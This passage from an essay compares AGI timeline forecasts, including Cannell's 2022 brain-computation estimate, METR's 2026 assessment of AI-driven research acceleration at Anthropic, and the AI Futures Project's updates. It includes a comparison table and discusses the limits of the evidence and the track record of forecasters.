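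The biggest change came in November 2026. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, summarise estimates by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. Lifland and colleagues calculated from this that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even Kokotajlo's forecast, the most aggressive in the group, had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by then.

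The group now expects AI that can replace all human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. It gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will exist before 2028. That milestone is harder than Cannell's and the deadline is years earlier, so anyone who accepts those numbers should think a 75% chance by 2032 is too low, or at least not too high.

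There are good reasons to be cautious about the new dates. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the central estimate. METR also says that much of that evidence has several plausible interpretations. And in Epoch AI's test the previous month, models were far behind people at inventing a training method. METR's estimate and Epoch AI's result could both be right, since AI can greatly speed up research by writing code and running experiments while people still supply the main ideas. To replace all the researchers, AI would have to supply those ideas too.

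Here are several of these forecasts beside Cannell's:

| Forecast | Based on | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cannell, October 2022 | Brain computation | AGI | 75% by 2032 |
| AI Futures model, December 2025 | Length of coding tasks | Full automation of coding | About 2032 |
| Prediction markets, December 2025 | Traders' and forecasters' judgement | AGI | 50% by 2030 |
| Revenue trend, December 2025 | AI companies' sales | $100 trillion a year | End of 2031 |
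| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Length of coding tasks | Full automation of coding | Median mid-2028 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Speed of AI research and other trends | Better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35% to 65% before 2028 |

The revenue forecast is the crudest. It starts from annual sales of about $20 billion and assumes they keep growing 4.1-fold a year until they approach the size of the world economy. The AI Futures Project calls the forecast somewhat silly, because every earlier technology boom has levelled off, but gives it some weight.

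In 2022, Cannell's date looked early, but it now looks ordinary or even late. Forecasters as a group have also tended to underestimate the pace of AI progress. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, scored predictions about the previous 18 months for *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but still underestimated it, and only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic. The AI Futures Project's scenario, AI 2027, is an exception. The project found that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised that figure to about 75%.

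Cannell's agreement with the newer forecasts only weakly supports his reasoning. Those forecasts base the requirement for AGI on benchmarks, revenue or the speed of research, and would give the same dates if nobody had ever estimated the computation in a brain. The AI Futures Project does think forecasts based on the brain have a surprisingly good record, since Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg predicted as early as about 2000 that AGI would arrive in the late 2020s. Moravec's record is less clear, because Cannell credits him with a prediction of 2028, but the AI Futures Project reports that in 1988 he predicted 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040.
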